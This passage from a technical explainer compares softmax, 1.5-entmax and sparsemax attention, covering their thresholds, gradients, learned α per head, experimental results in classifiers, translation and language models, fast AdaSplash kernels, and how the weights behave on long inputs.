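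### The three normalisers side by side

| Normaliser | α | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 0.532 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 | 4 |
| 1.5-entmax | 1.5 | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.005 | 0 | 3 |
| Sparsemax | 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Moving from softmax to 1.5-entmax hardly changes the second weight, so the top position gains almost exactly what the last two lose. The third position keeps half a per cent of the weight, so a display that marks every nonzero weight would mark a word that contributes very little.

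### How far behind the top a score can fall

Under α-entmax, a score that is 1/(α − 1) or more below the top score always gets zero weight. The argument is the same as for sparsemax once the scores are multiplied by α − 1, which turns a gap of 1/(α − 1) into a gap of 1. A gap of 1 is enough for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 10 for α = 1.1, but no finite gap is enough for softmax.

A position whose score exceeds every other by this much therefore gets all the weight. Blondel and colleagues call this lead the separation margin. They study normalisers as the last layer of a classifier, where the matching training loss reaches exactly zero once the correct class leads by the margin. They show that such a margin exists only for entropies whose normalisers can assign zero weight.

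As with sparsemax, several other high scores can push a position out at a smaller gap. To find out whether they do, set τ equal to the position's scaled score and add up the weights that the higher positions would then have. If they already use up the whole weight of 1, nothing is left for it. A position therefore stays in the support only if

Σ ((α − 1) × gap)^(1/(α−1)) < 1,

where the sum runs over its gaps to all higher scores. For sparsemax, the gaps themselves must add up to less than 1. For 1.5-entmax, their squares must add up to less than 4. The third position in the example is 1.5 and 1.0 behind the two above it. The gaps add up to 2.5, so sparsemax excludes it, while the squares add up to 3.25, so 1.5-entmax keeps it.

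Squaring makes small gaps between scores matter less in 1.5-entmax than in sparsemax, and the relative difference grows with the number of words. If 49 words in a 50-word sentence have the same score and one word is lower, sparsemax drops that word once it is about 0.02 behind, while 1.5-entmax keeps it until it is about 0.29 behind. 1.5-entmax can still drop a word that is only slightly behind if enough other words score higher.

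For fixed scores, raising α can shrink the support but never enlarge it. In the example, the fourth position's weight reaches zero at α ≈ 1.29, the third's at α ≈ 1.54 and the second's at α = 3.

### Zero weight as distance

Statisticians have used functions of the same shape for decades. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point by averaging known values, with more weight on nearby points. The kernel is the function that turns distance into weight. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention does the same thing if all queries and keys have length 1. The squared distance between a query q and a key k is then 2 − 2q·k, so a higher dot product means a shorter distance.

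Under that condition, softmax attention is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, the familiar bell curve, which never reaches zero. α-entmax corresponds to kernels proportional to

(1 − d²/h²)^(1/(α−1))

for distances d up to a radius h, and zero beyond it. At α = 2 this is the Epanechnikov kernel and at α = 1.5 the biweight kernel, both standard tools for estimating densities. The radius is not fixed in advance. For each query, it takes the value that makes the attention weights sum to one, so h does the work of the threshold, and a weight of zero means that the key lies outside the radius.

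Ordinary transformers do not normalise queries and keys to length 1, so a key can score highly because its vector is long, even if it is not especially close to the query. The equivalence with distance then no longer holds exactly. Santos and colleagues ran their experiments on Memory Mosaics, an architecture that does normalise its keys.

### The Jacobian

The derivatives also vary smoothly from softmax to sparsemax. Differentiating the threshold formula shows that a small change in the scores changes weight i by

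sᵢ × (change in score i − average change),

where sᵢ = pᵢ^(2−α) inside the support and 0 outside it, and the average is weighted by the s values. In matrix form:

J = Diag(s) − ssᵀ/Σsⱼ.

For softmax, s is the list of weights. For sparsemax, s is 1 for every position in the support, so only membership in the support matters. For 1.5-entmax, sᵢ is the square root of the weight. A position with a weight of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 0.01 under softmax, 0.1 under 1.5-entmax and 1 under sparsemax.

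Two positions that share all the weight show the effect. The table gives the rate at which the first weight responds to its own score:

| Normaliser | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.354 | 0.091 |
| Sparsemax | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Under 1.5-entmax, attention weights respond less to changes in the scores as one position takes most of the weight, but this effect is weaker than under softmax. Peters and colleagues suggest that gradients that depend on the sizes of the weights may be more informative than those of sparsemax. Their experiments compare whole trained models, so they do not test this explanation separately.

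In the earlier training example, the loss rates (0.2, −0.4, −1.0, 0) made the third word the most useful one. The gradients for the scores are:

| Normaliser | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.004 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

With 1.5-entmax, the third word gets only 0.5% of the weight, but the gradient for its score is negative, so gradient descent still raises the score noticeably. Under sparsemax, that gradient is zero.

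The square root also changes how a word leaves the support. Under 1.5-entmax, the sensitivity fades out along with the weight instead of dropping abruptly at zero, as it does under sparsemax. With two positions whose scores are t and 0, the first weight is

½ + (t/8)√(8 − t²)

for t between −2 and 2, with 0 below that range and 1 above it. At t = 1 this gives 0.83, between softmax's 0.73 and sparsemax's 1. The curve flattens before it meets 0 and 1, while sparsemax has corners there. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that α-entmax has continuous first derivatives for every α below 2.

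### A tendency towards sparsity

The gaps of 1 and 2 are fixed, but the scores are not. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, point out that at any α above 1 a model can make its attention sparser or denser by rescaling the matrices that produce queries and keys. Applying 1.5-entmax to multiples of the example scores shows how much room that leaves:

| Scores multiplied by | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Support |
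|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.404 | 0.328 | 0.201 | 0.068 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.357 | 0.121 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.005 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same normaliser can keep every position or only one, depending on how much the scores differ. *EntmaxKV* (2026), which describes a method for generating text faster with entmax attention, therefore says that α controls the "propensity to sparsity". Two models with the same α can have very different numbers of zeros, and a sparsemax model with small score differences can be denser than a 1.5-entmax model with large ones. The set of positions kept also varies within a model from one query to the next. The number of positions a model uses therefore has to be counted after training.

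### Learning α for each attention head

Peters and colleagues chose α by hand, which is practical for a model with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many heads, and some spread their attention widely while others focus on single words. The translation models of Correia and colleagues have six layers and three kinds of attention, with eight heads of each kind per layer, or 144 heads in total. Tuning α separately for each head would take far too many training runs, so they learned the values during ordinary training.

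Each head gets one extra trainable number a, with

α = 1 + sigmoid(a).

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so α stays strictly between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). The sigmoid's inputs start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network.

Training a requires the derivative of every weight with respect to α. Standard software cannot simply read this off, because α-entmax is defined as the solution of an optimisation problem and τ itself depends on α. Correia and colleagues differentiate the condition that the weights sum to one, solve for the change in τ, and substitute the result into the threshold formula. Let p̃ᵢ be sᵢ divided by the sum of all s values, and let hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ. For positions in the support and α above 1, the weight changes with α at the rate

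(pᵢ − p̃ᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (hᵢ − p̃ᵢ Σhⱼ)/(α − 1).

For the example scores at α = 1.5, the rates are about 0.23, −0.05 and −0.18 for the first three positions. A slightly higher α would therefore give the top word more weight, taken mostly from the third.

Multiplying these rates by the loss rates from the training example and adding the products gives about 0.25. This sum is positive, so the loss would rise with α. Training therefore lowers α, which gives the useful third word more weight. An excluded word has a rate of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Lowering α can bring an excluded word back, but only the words still in the support determine whether α goes down.

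The sigmoid slows changes in α near 1 and 2, the ends of its range. Its slope is (α − 1)(2 − α), which is 0.25 at α = 1.5 but less than 0.05 at α = 1.95, so a head close to sparsemax (α = 2) moves away from it slowly.

A head that learns α can move it close to 1, which lets the head keep large differences between its weights and still exclude almost no words. Rescaling the scores does not allow this, because shrinking them brings excluded words back but also evens out the weights of the words already in the support.

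## Sparsity, accuracy and speed in trained models

Researchers have counted the nonzero attention weights in trained classifiers and translation systems with sparse attention, and compared the accuracy of these models with that of softmax models. Replacing softmax in attention usually changed accuracy very little. The extra computing time was small for short sentences but, until 2025, large for long texts.

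### Text classifiers

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, compared the three normalisers in small recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. They used two sets of film reviews (SST, with single sentences, and IMDB, with whole reviews), news articles (AgNews), customer reviews (Yelp) and the sentence pairs of SNLI, where attention covers only the premise. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

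| Dataset | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 86.16 | 86.11 | 86.27 |
| IMDB | 91.79 | 91.72 | 91.52 |
| AgNews | 96.28 | 96.30 | 96.37 |
| Yelp | 75.80 | 75.72 | 75.72 |
| SNLI | 78.34 | 79.20 | 78.78 |

The normalisers differ by at most 0.27 points on every task except SNLI, where the largest gap is 0.86 points, or about 84 of 9,824 test pairs. Even gaps of that size can be unreliable. Softmax led both alternatives by about a point on the SST validation data, but that lead disappeared on the test data. Attention can also add little on some of these tasks, since a linear model that ignores word order reached 95.62% on AgNews.

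The average number of words with nonzero weight varied much more:

| Dataset | Average length | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 4.65 | 2.59 |
| IMDB | 280 | 28.23 | 12.94 |
| AgNews | 38 | 5.65 | 4.14 |
| Yelp | 130 | 60.61 | 23.86 |
| SNLI (premise) | 14 | 12.96 | 8.27 |

Sparsemax always kept fewer words than 1.5-entmax, but the dataset affected sparsity at least as much as the normaliser did. With 1.5-entmax, the classifier kept about 10% of the words in an IMDB review and almost half of those in a Yelp review, although Yelp reviews are shorter. Yelp has five classes and IMDB only two, so the Yelp task may depend on more of the text. On SNLI, 1.5-entmax dropped only about one word per premise, so its accuracy there provides little evidence about the effect of sparsity.

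### Sparse attention and sparse output

Models that generate text also use a normaliser in the output layer to turn the scores of all possible next words or characters into probabilities. A sparse normaliser there assigns zero probability to most continuations, whereas in attention it makes the model ignore parts of the input.

Peters and colleagues varied the two separately in a recurrent model for morphological inflection. Given "draw" and the labels for a past participle, for example, the model has to spell "drawn". Changing the output normaliser also changed the training loss to the one that matches it. The larger training sets had about 10,000 examples for each of 86 languages. Accuracy on them, averaged over three runs, was:

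| Output normaliser | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| Sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |

In models with softmax attention, switching the output from softmax to sparsemax raised accuracy by 1.44 points. Switching the attention to sparsemax while keeping the softmax output lowered accuracy by 2.17 points. When the output was sparse, the choice of attention normaliser changed accuracy by at most 0.39 points. The experiment does not show why sparse attention performed so poorly with a softmax output.

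With only about 1,000 examples per language, sparse attention raised the accuracy of a softmax-output model from 82.55% to 83.20% with 1.5-entmax and to 83.13% with sparsemax. This gain disappeared when Peters and colleagues combined the predictions of three runs, but the drop in accuracy on the larger training sets remained. Sparse output again helped more, reaching 84.95% with softmax attention. Most of the improvement they report for inflection therefore comes from the output layer and its loss function.

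Their main translation experiment changed the normaliser in attention and output together, so it cannot separate the two effects. The 1.5-entmax models scored highest in all six translation directions. From English to Romanian, they reached 28.84 BLEU, against 28.12 for softmax and 28.03 for sparsemax. A German-to-English test kept the output at α = 1.5 and varied α only in the attention. Moving away from softmax raised validation accuracy very slightly. Varying α in the output had a much clearer effect, with the best value at around 1.33.

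For each output word in German-to-English translation, the softmax model gave weight to every source token, 24.25 on average. The 1.5-entmax model gave weight to an average of 5.55 tokens and the sparsemax model to 3.75. The 1.5-entmax model still translated well, although it gave no weight to more than three quarters of the source at each step.

### Translation with transformers

Correia and colleagues replaced softmax in all 144 attention heads of a translation transformer. One version used 1.5-entmax everywhere, and another learned a separate α for each head. BLEU scores were:

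| Translation | Training pairs | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 200,000 | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 300,000 | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 600,000 | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

Learning α gave the best result on the largest dataset, 0.91 points above softmax, but its other gains were at most 0.19 points. Correia and colleagues give one score per system, and Peters and colleagues had found uncertainties of up to 0.37 points across three runs of their recurrent models. A cautious reading is that sparse attention did not reduce accuracy, and that learning α may increase it when training data are plentiful.

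Most values of α fell early in training, and some rose again after about a thousand steps. Correia and colleagues suggest that dense attention is more useful while the network is still uncertain. One encoder head dropped to about 1.3 before ending close to 2, so its starting value did not determine its final sparsity.

By the end of training on English to German, α in the encoder had split into two groups, one close to 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. In the decoder, α formed a single cluster for each kind of attention. The share of tokens with nonzero weight clustered similarly. Nearly all heads were sparse when α was fixed at 1.5, but when α was learned, a distinct group of heads gave weight to every token, and the encoder had many extremely sparse heads. Heads in the last layers tended to be denser than those in the first, and heads within a layer differed more from each other than with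 fixed α. Correia and colleagues take the dense group as a hint that making every head sparse may be a mistake. They also speculate that decoder heads stay denser because they have access only to the words produced so far, and would lose too much by excluding many of them.

Head diversity, a measure of how much the attention weights of heads in the same layer differ, was higher in both sparse versions than with softmax. Correia and colleagues calculate it by averaging the heads' weights, taking the entropy of that average, and subtracting the mean entropy of the individual heads. The result is zero if all heads have the same weights. However, diversity can also rise just because each head's weights become more concentrated. For example, if one head has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two words and another has 0.3 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each head then moves all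 its weight to the word that already had the larger weight, diversity rises to 1. Higher diversity in a sparse model is therefore weak evidence that its heads have taken on more varied roles.

All three models had heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The softmax model had three, with a median weight of 93.5% on that token. The 1.5-entmax model had three, at 94.4%, and the model with learned α had four, at 95.9%. Each model also had a head that links question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence. Its average weight on the question mark was 98.5% with softmax, 97.0% with 1.5-entmax and 99.5% with learned α. In the learned-α model, this head had an α of only 1.05, so a word could score almost 20 below the top one and still keep some weight.

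A third role was clearer in the sparse models. Translation systems split rare words into pieces, and some heads in the first encoder layer joined the pieces by spreading weight over them. Correia and colleagues scored each head by how much weight it put on the other pieces of the same word. No softmax head scored above 80%, while the two best heads scored 83.3% and 85.6% with 1.5-entmax, and 88.5% and 89.8% with learned α. Sparsity made such roles somewhat sharper and easier to spot, but softmax heads had also specialised.

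### Why zeros do not save time by themselves

On short texts, sparse normalisers add little or no computing time. Treviso and Martins report the same training time per pass through the data for all three normalisers, from 10 seconds on SST to three hours on Yelp. In German-to-English translation, Peters and colleagues processed 14,500 words per second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact 1.5-entmax algorithm and 10,500 with bisection. The transformers of Correia and colleagues trained at 90% of softmax speed with 1.5-entmax and at 75% with learned α. None of the sparse models was faster than its softmax counterpart, even though most of their attention weights could be zero.

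If a position's weight is zero, the program can skip adding that position's value vector to the average. But to find the zeros, it must first compute the scores and then the threshold τ, which together make up much of the computation.

Memory traffic adds to the problem. A graphics processor (GPU) has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one on the chip, and moving numbers between them often takes longer than the arithmetic. In a text of 32,768 tokens, a single head comparing every token with every other produces more than a billion scores, or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of softmax attention, avoids storing the full table of scores. It loads queries and keys in blocks and keeps a running sum of the exponentials. When a new block changes the sum, it only has to rescale its partial result, so one pass over the keys is enough.

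Entmax does not allow this shortcut. Each weight is the scaled score minus τ, raised to a power, and a new block of scores can increase τ. A higher τ lowers the weights by different proportions and turns some into zeros, so no single rescaling corrects the partial result. Earlier implementations stored the whole table of scores and read it again at every step of the search for τ.

Speed also depends on where the zeros fall. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks, and a program can skip a block only if all its weights are zero. A block of 64 queries by 64 keys contains 4,096 weights. If 1% of weights were nonzero and scattered at random, the program could skip practically no blocks. Even with one nonzero weight in 10,000, a third of the blocks would need processing. Block sparsity, the share of blocks that are entirely zero, therefore matters more for speed than the share of zero weights. It is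 high only when the nonzero weights cluster.

### AdaSplash

*AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) addresses both the search for τ and the wasted work on empty blocks. For each trial value of τ, AdaSplash calculates the sum of the weights, as bisection does, but also how fast that sum changes with τ and how fast this rate itself changes. Halley's method, a standard way of solving equations, uses all three numbers to get close to the right value in one step. If the result falls outside the interval known to contain τ, the program takes a bisection step instead.

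For α = 1.5, this method reached the limit of machine precision in 3 steps, while bisection needed 23. On lists of 8,192 random scores, it took 2.38 milliseconds, compared with 36.67 for bisection. The three numbers are sums over positions, so the program can compute them block by block. It recomputes the scores on each pass instead of storing them, because the extra arithmetic takes less time than moving the scores to and from memory.

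After a few steps, AdaSplash marks every block that has at least one score above its query's threshold. It then computes the output from only the marked blocks. The backward pass also skips the unmarked blocks.

To test this in a complete model, Gonçalves and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 10 billion tokens with inputs of 1,024 tokens:

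| Attention | Seconds per training step | Peak memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with FlashAttention-2 | 0.98 | 52.5 |
| 1.5-entmax with AdaSplash | 1.03 | 52.5 |
| 1.5-entmax with sorting | 3.61 | 73.8 |
| 1.5-entmax with bisection | 7.78 | 77.6 |

AdaSplash reduced entmax's time penalty from almost eightfold with bisection to about 5%. The entmax model had a slightly lower validation loss than the softmax model, at 3.263 against 3.283. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, the entmax model scored 30.6% and the softmax model 30.4%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test is of little use for comparing models of this size.

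### AdaSplash-2 and its histogram

AdaSplash still reads the keys several times to find τ. AdaSplash-2, which Gonçalves and colleagues published in April 2026, starts the search much closer to the answer. It processes each block of queries in four phases:

1. Read all the keys and find the top score for each query.
2. Read the keys again and count how many scores fall into each of eight equal intervals below the top score. Estimate τ from the counts.
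3. Read the keys a third time to refine τ, usually in a single step, and mark the blocks that contain nonzero weights.
4. Compute the output from the marked blocks.

In the second phase, the program shifts the scaled scores so that the highest is 1. The threshold then lies between 0 and 1, and each interval is 0.125 wide. The program rounds every score down to the bottom of its interval, which leaves at most eight distinct values however long the text is, and the counts fit in the fast memory.

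In the running example, the scaled scores at α = 1.5 are (1.0, 0.75, 0.25, −0.5), so no shift is necessary. The fourth is below zero and cannot receive weight. The other three round down to 0.875, 0.75 and 0.25, and solving the quadratic equation for these values gives a threshold of τ ≈ 0.115. One step of Halley's method with the unrounded scores raises this to 0.1805, close to the exact threshold of 0.1808.

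Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too high and is too low by less than one interval. An estimate that is too low can mark unnecessary blocks, which takes a little extra time, but it cannot exclude a position that should have weight.

AdaSplash-2 matched or beat FlashAttention-2's speed once more than about 60% of blocks were empty, and was more than twice as fast at the highest sparsity. These tests used random inputs with adjustable sparsity on a single Nvidia A6000 GPU. The advantage comes mainly from the backward pass, which takes up most of the training time. The forward pass has to read the keys three times before it can compute any output, so it is slower than FlashAttention-2's unless many blocks are empty.

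In a second test, Gonçalves and colleagues measured speed at block sparsities taken from a trained language model, for texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their method's speed advantage grew with length because longer texts had more empty blocks. However, the sparsities came from one layer chosen because it was very sparse. Half of the model's heads were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens, so the gain for a whole model would be smaller. The comparison also leaves out FlashAttention-3, which is tuned for a newer generation of GPUs. It covers only training, and they leave a fully optimised version for generating text to future work.

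### Language models trained with entmax

Faster code made it practical to train larger language models with entmax from the start. With AdaSplash-2, Gonçalves and colleagues trained models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters at α = 1.5, alongside softmax models with the same design and data. They also varied how the models represent word order. RoPE, a common method, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. NAPE gives half the heads no position information and lowers the scores of distant tokens in the other half. The average scores on nine short-text benchmarks were:

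| Parameters | Training tokens | Position method | Softmax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 50 billion | RoPE | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| 350 million | 50 billion | NAPE | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | RoPE | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | NAPE | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 60 billion | NAPE | 53.7 | 54.4 |

With NAPE, the entmax models were on par with or better than the softmax models, but with RoPE the larger entmax model scored 1.3 points lower than its softmax counterpart. Gonçalves and colleagues nevertheless describe the entmax models as on par or better across the board. The RoPE result suggests that changing only the normaliser in an existing design may reduce accuracy somewhat. They also converted a trained softmax model to entmax and trained it on 10 billion more tokens. It scored 53.5, close to the 53.7 of a softmax model trained on 60 billion tokens.

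Vasylenko and colleagues also found comparable short-text scores for softmax and entmax in models with 420 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. Martins, who co-invented sparsemax, co-authored all these language-model studies, so other groups still need to confirm the results. The models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, and this work did not test entmax at that scale.

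Entmax has also worked in models that encode text instead of generating it. Gonçalves and colleagues trained two pretrained encoders, RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT, on 2 billion more tokens while gradually raising α from about 1 to 1.5 or 2. They tested how well the encoders found relevant documents in four collections. ModernBERT with α = 1.5 beat the softmax version on all four, by 0.7 to 7.6 points on a 100-point ranking measure. With α = 2 it still beat softmax on all four, but by less. RoBERTa with α = 1.5 did better than softmax on two collections, by 10.9 points on one of them, and slightly worse on the other two.

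## What happens to the weights as inputs grow longer

Language models with softmax and entmax attention perform about the same on short texts, but they differ more when the input is much longer than any in their training data. Softmax gives every added position some weight, so less remains for the words that matter. Researchers call this dispersion.

### Why softmax weights disperse

If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than Δ, every softmax weight over n positions lies between exp(−Δ)/n and exp(Δ)/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and extend it to whole transformers. A transformer reads tokens from a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so its hidden states, and therefore its scores, stay bounded however long the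 text is. In every softmax head that attends to the whole text, all the weights must therefore shrink towards zero as the text grows.

How soon this happens depends on Δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, and found an average Δ of 5.69 across its heads. At that length, a head with the average Δ can give a single token at most 7% of its weight. The largest Δ was 14.78, which in principle lets a head keep half its weight on one token among 2.6 million. The theorem still applies to that head, but it matters only at extreme lengths.

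### A lead of 3 and a lead of 0.5

Take an input in which one relevant position scores 3 above all the others, which tie. Its weight is:

| Positions | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.691 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.169 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |

With a score lead of 3, the relevant position gets about 20 times as much softmax weight as any other, however long the input, but its share of the total shrinks as positions are added. To keep half the weight, it would need a lead of 2.2 among 10 positions and 9.2 among 10,000. Sparsemax gives it all the weight once its lead reaches 1, and 1.5-entmax does so at 2, so under either a lead of 3 is enough at any length.

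With a lead of only 0.5, the weights are:

| Positions | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.283 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.119 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.079 | 0.5005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.067 | 0.50005 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from a formula that Vasylenko and colleagues derive. As n grows, the top weight approaches ((α − 1) × lead)^(1/(α−1)) and every other weight approaches zero. This limit for the top weight is 0.5 for sparsemax and 0.25² = 0.0625 for 1.5-entmax.

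None of the weights in this second example is zero. With 10,000 positions, sparsemax gives half the total weight to the 9,999 irrelevant ones, and 1.5-entmax gives them 93%. A sparse normaliser stops the top weight from vanishing, but it can still spread the rest over many positions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding a token to the input leaves all existing entmax weights unchanged if the new token's score is low enough. In the running example (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0), the cut-off for 1.5-entmax is about 0.36, so adding a thousand words that each score 0 would not change the existing weights. Under softmax, the same words would reduce the first word's weight from 0.532 to 0.007.

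Their second result concerns entropy, which is at most log n for n positions. With bounded scores and a fixed temperature, softmax entropy divided by log n approaches 1, its value for equal weights, as n grows. Entmax entropy cannot exceed log s, where s is the number of positions with nonzero weight. If s stays fixed, the entropy stays bounded. If s grows like the square root of n, the entropy can still rise, but to no more than about half of log n.

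This guarantee depends on the support growing more slowly than the input. In the example with a lead of 0.5, the support is the whole input, so the entropy bound log s equals log n. Entropy divided by log n approaches 0.5 under sparsemax and 0.94, which is close to full dispersion, under 1.5-entmax.

The zeros also affect how information and gradients travel through many layers. With softmax, the final hidden states of two long texts can become almost identical when the texts differ only in that one repeats the last token. Vasylenko and colleagues construct inputs for which entmax keeps these states distinct, which shows that the collapse is avoidable but not that trained models avoid it. They also point out that entmax leaves fewer paths for gradients, on the order of s^L instead of n^L in a network with L layers. In an eight-layer model trained to copy text, gradient norms were up to six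 times as large with entmax as with softmax.

### Rescaling softmax

Softmax weights spread out as the input grows because the gaps between scores stay the same. Widening the gaps is an obvious remedy, and it doesn't require any weights to be exactly zero.

The adaptive temperature method of Veličković and colleagues applies softmax once, measures the entropy of the weights, and uses a fitted curve to choose a temperature for a second pass. The curve never raises the temperature above 1. In the running example, the softmax weights have an entropy of 1.05, so the curve gives a temperature of about 0.74, and the top weight rises from 0.53 to 0.60. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

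Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, ties the scaling to length instead. Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by s log n before applying softmax, where s is a number that each head learns. This gives

pᵢ = n^(s zᵢ) / (n^(s z₁) + … + n^(s zₙ)).

Scalable-Softmax multiplies each score by s log n before applying softmax, where n is the number of positions. As the input grows, the top score's weight approaches 1 if it leads every other score by more than 1/s, but all weights approach 0 if the scores lie within 1/s of each other. For example, when s = 0.43 and the other scores are equal, a lead of 3 gives the top position a weight of 0.68 among 10 positions and 0.94 among 10,000. With a lead of only 0.5, its weight falls towards 0.

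Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with Scalable-Softmax on 1,024 tokens could then find a planted seven-digit number in texts about ten times as long, where softmax models failed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because all the models ran with a RoPE setting changed 50-fold, which hurt the softmax model even on short texts. In separate tests in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), Scalable-Softmax helped with almost all the position methods tried.

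### When entmax ignores too much

Entmax can exclude relevant words as texts grow longer. 1.5-entmax gives zero weight to any word that scores 2 or more below the highest, whatever the length of the text, but longer texts tend to have a wider range of scores. For n independent scores drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap between highest and lowest grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), which gives about 5.8σ for 64 tokens and 9.4σ for 65,536. A growing share of the input therefore falls below the cut-off. This does no harm if the task depends on one word, but if the number of relevant words grows with the text, entmax at a fixed temperature may exclude many of them.

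Vasylenko and colleagues address this with Adaptive-Scalable Entmax, or ASEntmax:

ASEntmax(z) = α-entmax((δ + β(log n)^γ) z).

The bracketed term multiplies the scores, so it acts as an inverse temperature. Each head computes β and γ from the hidden state of the current token, so they depend on content as well as length. β is always positive, so a positive γ sharpens the weights as the text grows, while a negative γ makes the multiplier shrink towards δ, which keeps more words in the support. With δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, the multiplier exactly offsets the widening range of scores in the bell-curve approximation.

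With δ, β and γ all set to 1, the sharpening multiplier for 21 positions is 1 + log 21 ≈ 4.04, which raises the lead of 0.5 to 2.02. From that length on, 1.5-entmax gives the top position all the weight, whereas without the multiplier its weight would fall towards 0.0625. The same multiplier would also give zero weight to a second relevant word 0.5 behind the first, so the model has to learn when to sharpen.

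The evidence for this particular formula is modest. Vasylenko and colleagues repeated Nakanishi's experiment with separate multipliers for each head and found that heads differed greatly. The curve with γ explained 17% of the variation in the learned multipliers, compared with 12% for a straight line.

### Distance penalties and hard cut-offs

Position methods also change which tokens are above the threshold. ALiBi subtracts m × d from the score of a token d positions back, where the slope m differs between heads. Under softmax, this makes weights shrink with distance without reaching zero, while entmax gives tokens beyond some distance a weight of exactly zero.

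The cut-off follows from the gap rule. Let R be the range of the scores before the penalty, and m the penalty's slope. The current token has no penalty, so the score of a token d positions back can exceed the current token's by at most R − m × d. Once m × d reaches R + 1/(α − 1), the distant token's score is at least 1/(α − 1) lower than the current token's, and it gets no weight. With a range of 6, a slope of 0.5 and α = 1.5, the head gives no weight to tokens 16 or more positions back, however long the text is.

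ALiBi also protects softmax from dispersion. Its penalty grows without limit as distance increases, so the scores are no longer bounded and the combined weight of all distant tokens stays small. But heads that attend only to nearby words cannot retrieve a fact from far back, so NAPE uses ALiBi in only half the heads. RoPE is less predictable. Its rotations make scores rise and fall with distance, so entmax can exclude separate bands of the text.

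### Tests on small tasks

Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 64 tokens and tested them on far longer ones. In their associative recall task, the input lists pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long, and ends with four keys whose values the model must write out. All the models below used NAPE and were almost perfect at the training length. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct answers:

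| Normaliser | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 34.2 | 3.0 |
| Softmax with ASEntmax's scaling | 98.7 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 21.7 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 35.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.3 |

ASEntmax still answered 95.3% correctly at about 1,000 times the training length. Plain 1.5-entmax, which also produces zero weights, did worse than softmax up to 16,384 tokens, so zero weights alone were not enough. Adaptive scaling alone also failed at the greatest length. The position method mattered more than the normaliser. With RoPE, no model answered more than 5% correctly even at 256 tokens.

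These scores come from the best single run across three random seeds and several learning rates, so typical results may be lower.

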